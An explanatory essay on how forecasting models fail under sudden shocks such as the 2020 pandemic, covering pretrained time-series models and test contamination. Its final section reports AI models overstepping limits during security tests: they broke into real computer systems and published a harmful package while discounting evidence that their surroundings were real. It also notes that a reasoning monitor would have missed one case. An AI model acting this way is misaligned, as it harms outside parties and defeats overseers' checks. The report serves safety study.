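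Many systems can also fail at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each use a model with a 1% chance of failing badly in any year. If the failures are independent, about 10 firms have one in a typical year, and almost never more than 25. If all the firms use the same model and it fails everywhere or nowhere, all 1,000 have a failure in about one year out of 100, and none do in the other years. The average number of failures is the same, but the bad year is much harder to deal with. In 2020, firms' separate models failed together because customers' behavior changed at the same time. Firms that build on the same general-purpose model could also fail together because of a fault in the model or an update to it, as with AI shopping agents.

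A third lesson is that wrong outputs can look normal. An order for 100 packs seems reasonable to anyone who doesn't know that customers want 300. The problem may be worse with language models, because they can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer.

Recovery in 2020 depended on people who could take over from the models. Fraud managers at American Express wrote overrides, and Stitch Fix's stylists anticipated what customers would want. In Fortune's *This is not a drill* (2020), Jay Schuren of the software company DataRobot advised firms to find out which models and inputs were most sensitive to extreme events. Finding this out is harder for a general-purpose model because its users keep giving it new kinds of tasks.

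### Language models and events after training

A language model learns to predict text, and its knowledge of the world stops at the date of its newest training data. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou et al., 2021) found that the models of the time were less accurate on text written after their training period, and that their accuracy fell further as time passed. Making the models larger did not solve the problem, but continually updating them with new text helped. They became less accurate for much the same reason as a retailer's forecasts did in the pandemic, because the world had changed since their training data was collected.

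Searching the web gives current models a way round this limit. In 2020, firms often had to redesign a model to add a new factor. The World Economic Forum (2020) doubted in May that this was worth the time and expense for stock control, because the new buying patterns might not last. A general-purpose model can take in new facts as text, without a redesign. At the end of March 2020, such a model could have read about the CARES Act and warned a bank that its default forecast left out income support and paused payments. It would still have had to estimate the size of the effect without a close precedent.

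There is some evidence that information about a shock improves forecasts. In Wang, Goude and Yao's tests on French electricity, adding an index of government restrictions cut the pretrained model TabICL's error during lockdown by more than half. But the researchers chose the index and put it in a form the model could use. A general-purpose model would have to find and weight the relevant facts itself.

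Asking a current model to forecast April 2020 is not a fair test, because its training data include accounts of what happened. No shock as sudden and widespread as the pandemic has occurred since models gained access to search, though the tariffs of 2025 were a milder test.

### Pretrained forecasting models

Some newer forecasting models are also more flexible than those of 2020. As *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains, developers train a time-series foundation model once on a large and varied collection of series. The model can then forecast a new series from that series' recent history without retraining. Examples include Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai.

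Several of these models cope well with a change in level because they rescale each series before forecasting. They subtract the average of the recent history, divide by its standard deviation, make a forecast and then reverse both steps. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, show that any model of this form satisfies:

f(ax + b) = a × f(x) + b

Here x is the recent history, f(x) is the forecast, a is any positive number and b is any constant. If a shop's sales triple and the history contains only weeks since the change, the forecast triples too, and the percentage error stays the same. Models built from decision trees usually can't scale their forecasts this way. But this property doesn't protect against errors while the history still includes the jump, as it would have in March 2020.

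Bishi and colleagues tested the forecasting models Chronos-2 and TimesFM on nine shifts in road traffic, such as from weekdays to weekends. In seven of the nine, accuracy stayed the same or improved. Standard measures of how far the data had shifted were poor predictors of how much accuracy would suffer. In one dataset, weekends had the smallest measured shift but raised the error by up to 29%. The models were given only about five days of history there, so they had no earlier weekend to draw on when forecasting a Saturday. That can't be the whole explanation, because the history was even shorter in the other two datasets, where weekends caused no such increase. These shifts also happen every week, so the test provides little evidence about sudden breaks.

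Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial data in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly (*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*). Models that had not received the date of the change made errors almost ten times their usual size when it came, and needed several more observations to recover. A model that received the date one step after the change recovered at once. The Kalman filter for French electricity likewise adapted much faster when researchers supplied the date of the lockdown.

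The researchers then gave a pretrained model the dates of policy changes that affected infectious diseases in Thailand. This cut the error by about 25% for forecasts made just before a change, when the data could not yet show it. The advantage faded as new data arrived. Every version of the model, including the one without dates, received the expected direction of the change. In March 2020, a shop often had little warning of a lockdown and might not have known whether it would raise or lower sales of a particular product.

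The newest pretrained models can also use outside information, such as prices or restrictions, without retraining. According to *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), they infer its effect from examples in the data they receive. This removes the problem of fixed inputs, but a shop that had never closed would have no examples of a closure to give the model.

Another approach, described in *CTRL* (2026), gives language-model agents statistics on how a series has changed. The agents write a diagnosis, adjust the forecast's scale and level, and can lower its stated confidence. Such a system could explain its adjustment to a planner, but it can't calculate the statistics until it has some data from after the change.

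In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) tested three pretrained models on New Zealand's economic growth data from 1999 to 2024. The models became less accurate during rapid shocks but recovered faster than classical models. The result seems encouraging, but developers trained all three after 2020, so pandemic data may have helped them.

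*Position* (2026), which criticises the idea of a universal forecasting model, proposes judging models by their time to recovery, the number of steps after a break until the error returns to its earlier level. If sales jump to a new level, a forecast that averages the previous four weeks recovers in the fifth week. This measure captures the delay that mattered most in 2020, but it ignores how large the errors were in the meantime. It can also make a useful repair look like a failure. The best combination of French electricity models was still slightly less accurate in late spring 2020 than before lockdown, so by this measure it might not have recovered, even though it had regained most of its lost accuracy.

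### Why a test on 2020 data can be unfair

A test is unfair if the model was trained on the answers. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) tracked the use of 401 datasets in work on 22 pretrained models. Only 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. Developers often rename, rescale or combine datasets, which makes overlaps hard to find.

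Even if the test series is removed from the training data, other series can reveal what happened in the test period. German share prices through 2020 include the March crash, so training on them helps a model forecast American share prices for that month. Meyer and colleagues tested this by training two versions of a small model on hundreds of unrelated series and seven stock indices. The indices ended in December 2019 for one version and in December 2020 for the other. Both versions had to forecast the American S&P 500 index through the crash without having trained on it.

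| | Indices end in 2019 | Indices end in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error up to 1 May 2020 | about 217 | about 190 |
| Average error afterwards | 108.7 | 108.3 |

The version trained on data from 2020 had about 12% lower error during the crash and almost the same error afterwards. It did better in eight of ten runs, which would happen about 5% of the time if neither version had an advantage. The experiment covers only one crash and one index. But the stock indices for 2020 made up less than 1% of the training data, so even a small amount of leaked information may affect a result.

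An experiment on public transport in Madrid, which Meyer and colleagues cite, found a larger effect. Training on bus, road and train data from the test period cut the error for metro passengers by 43%, even though none of the training data came from the metro.

This problem weakens some of the best results for pretrained models. The current version of *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, first released in 2024) found that pretrained models did relatively better on American economic data after the pandemic began. It warns that the training data included the pandemic and later years. At least three of the models had also trained on many of the series in the test. Language models have the same problem, since one that forecasts inflation for 2021 may have trained on text that gives the actual figure.

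Researchers have several ways to avoid the problem, each with a drawback.

| Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Train only on data available at the time | Developers have to build a new model |
| Create artificial breaks after training | They may not resemble real ones |
| Test on data from after the training date | The period may contain no shock |
| Register forecasts before the outcomes exist | Researchers have to wait for the results |

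In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) used the first method, training a small model on about ten million artificial series, including some with sudden jumps and spikes. They then adapted it to each month's economic data as first published, using no later figures. The model was at least as accurate as Chronos-2 in most comparisons. It could have been a fair test of the first months of the pandemic, but the economists left January to June 2020 out of the scores so that a few extreme months would not dominate them.

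*TS-Fault* (2026) uses the second method, adding faults to series at test time so that a model can't have memorised them.

The third method, testing on later data, may still make a model look better than it is. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) found that models keep an advantage in areas covered in their training, even when every test figure is new. A firm whose data resemble the training data does get this advantage, but other firms shouldn't expect it.

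Two public projects use the fourth method. *Impermanent* (2026) collects forecasts and scores them as outcomes arrive, and *TS-Arena* (2025) has done the same with energy data for a year. If another sudden shock occurs, such projects will have forecasts recorded before anyone knew about it.

### AI models that discounted the evidence around them

Access to information helps only if a model uses it properly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target. It was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open.

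Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. After a closer investigation, it concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task, and had been reckless about possible harm. The company examined three of the cases in depth:

- Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. It published a harmful software package, which real systems installed.
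- An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete copy. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it continued.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise.

In the first two cases, as in the failures of 2020, conditions differed from what the system had learned or been told. But a retailer's model in March 2020 had no input that could reveal the lockdown, while Mythos 5 had evidence that it was dealing with a real system. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could interpret the evidence but didn't do so reliably while working on its task.

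A calculation shows why this differs from outdated statistics. Suppose a model starts with a 1% estimate that its surroundings are real, because past tests were nearly always simulated. It then sees several independent signs, each five times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. If it weighs them correctly, it multiplies the odds that its surroundings are real by five for each sign, but if it discounts them, it might multiply those odds by only 1.2.

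| Signs seen | Estimate with correct weighing | Estimate with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 86% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 99% | 2.9% |

An outdated starting estimate becomes more accurate as evidence arrives, just as a sales forecast catches up with new demand. If a model discounts that evidence, its estimate can stay wrong for much longer, and more recent training data wouldn't necessarily help. Anthropic found no single cause for this bias but reports that newer models show less of it, possibly because of changes in their training.

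When Anthropic edited the record to make the signs of a real system clearer, Mythos 5 reported a greater chance of harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A wrong estimate therefore doesn't fully explain its behavior. In a forecasting system, this would be a fault in the decision rule as well as in the prediction, because even a 3% chance of damaging a stranger's computer is a good reason to stop and ask.

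The incidents with advanced models also support the lessons about testing and supervision. Anthropic's earlier tests had never given a model both mixed signs about whether it was in a simulation and a task with no permitted solution. All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, and four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Other safeguards, including one that blocks dangerous actions as they happen, would have caught it.

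People were slow to notice the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026. Anthropic found it only in August, after an automated search of about 141,000 records had missed it. Anthropic has an interest in how outsiders judge its models, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

In a later simulation based on the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their environment was simulated, which was true this time. So the test can't show how often they would cause harm in a real system.

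Unlike a sales forecasting model in 2020, a general-purpose model can, in principle, stop and ask for help. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, had no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems. Anthropic has not yet studied that case as closely as the others, but it suggests a simple precaution, which is to give the model a working way to stop and have someone available to respond when it does.
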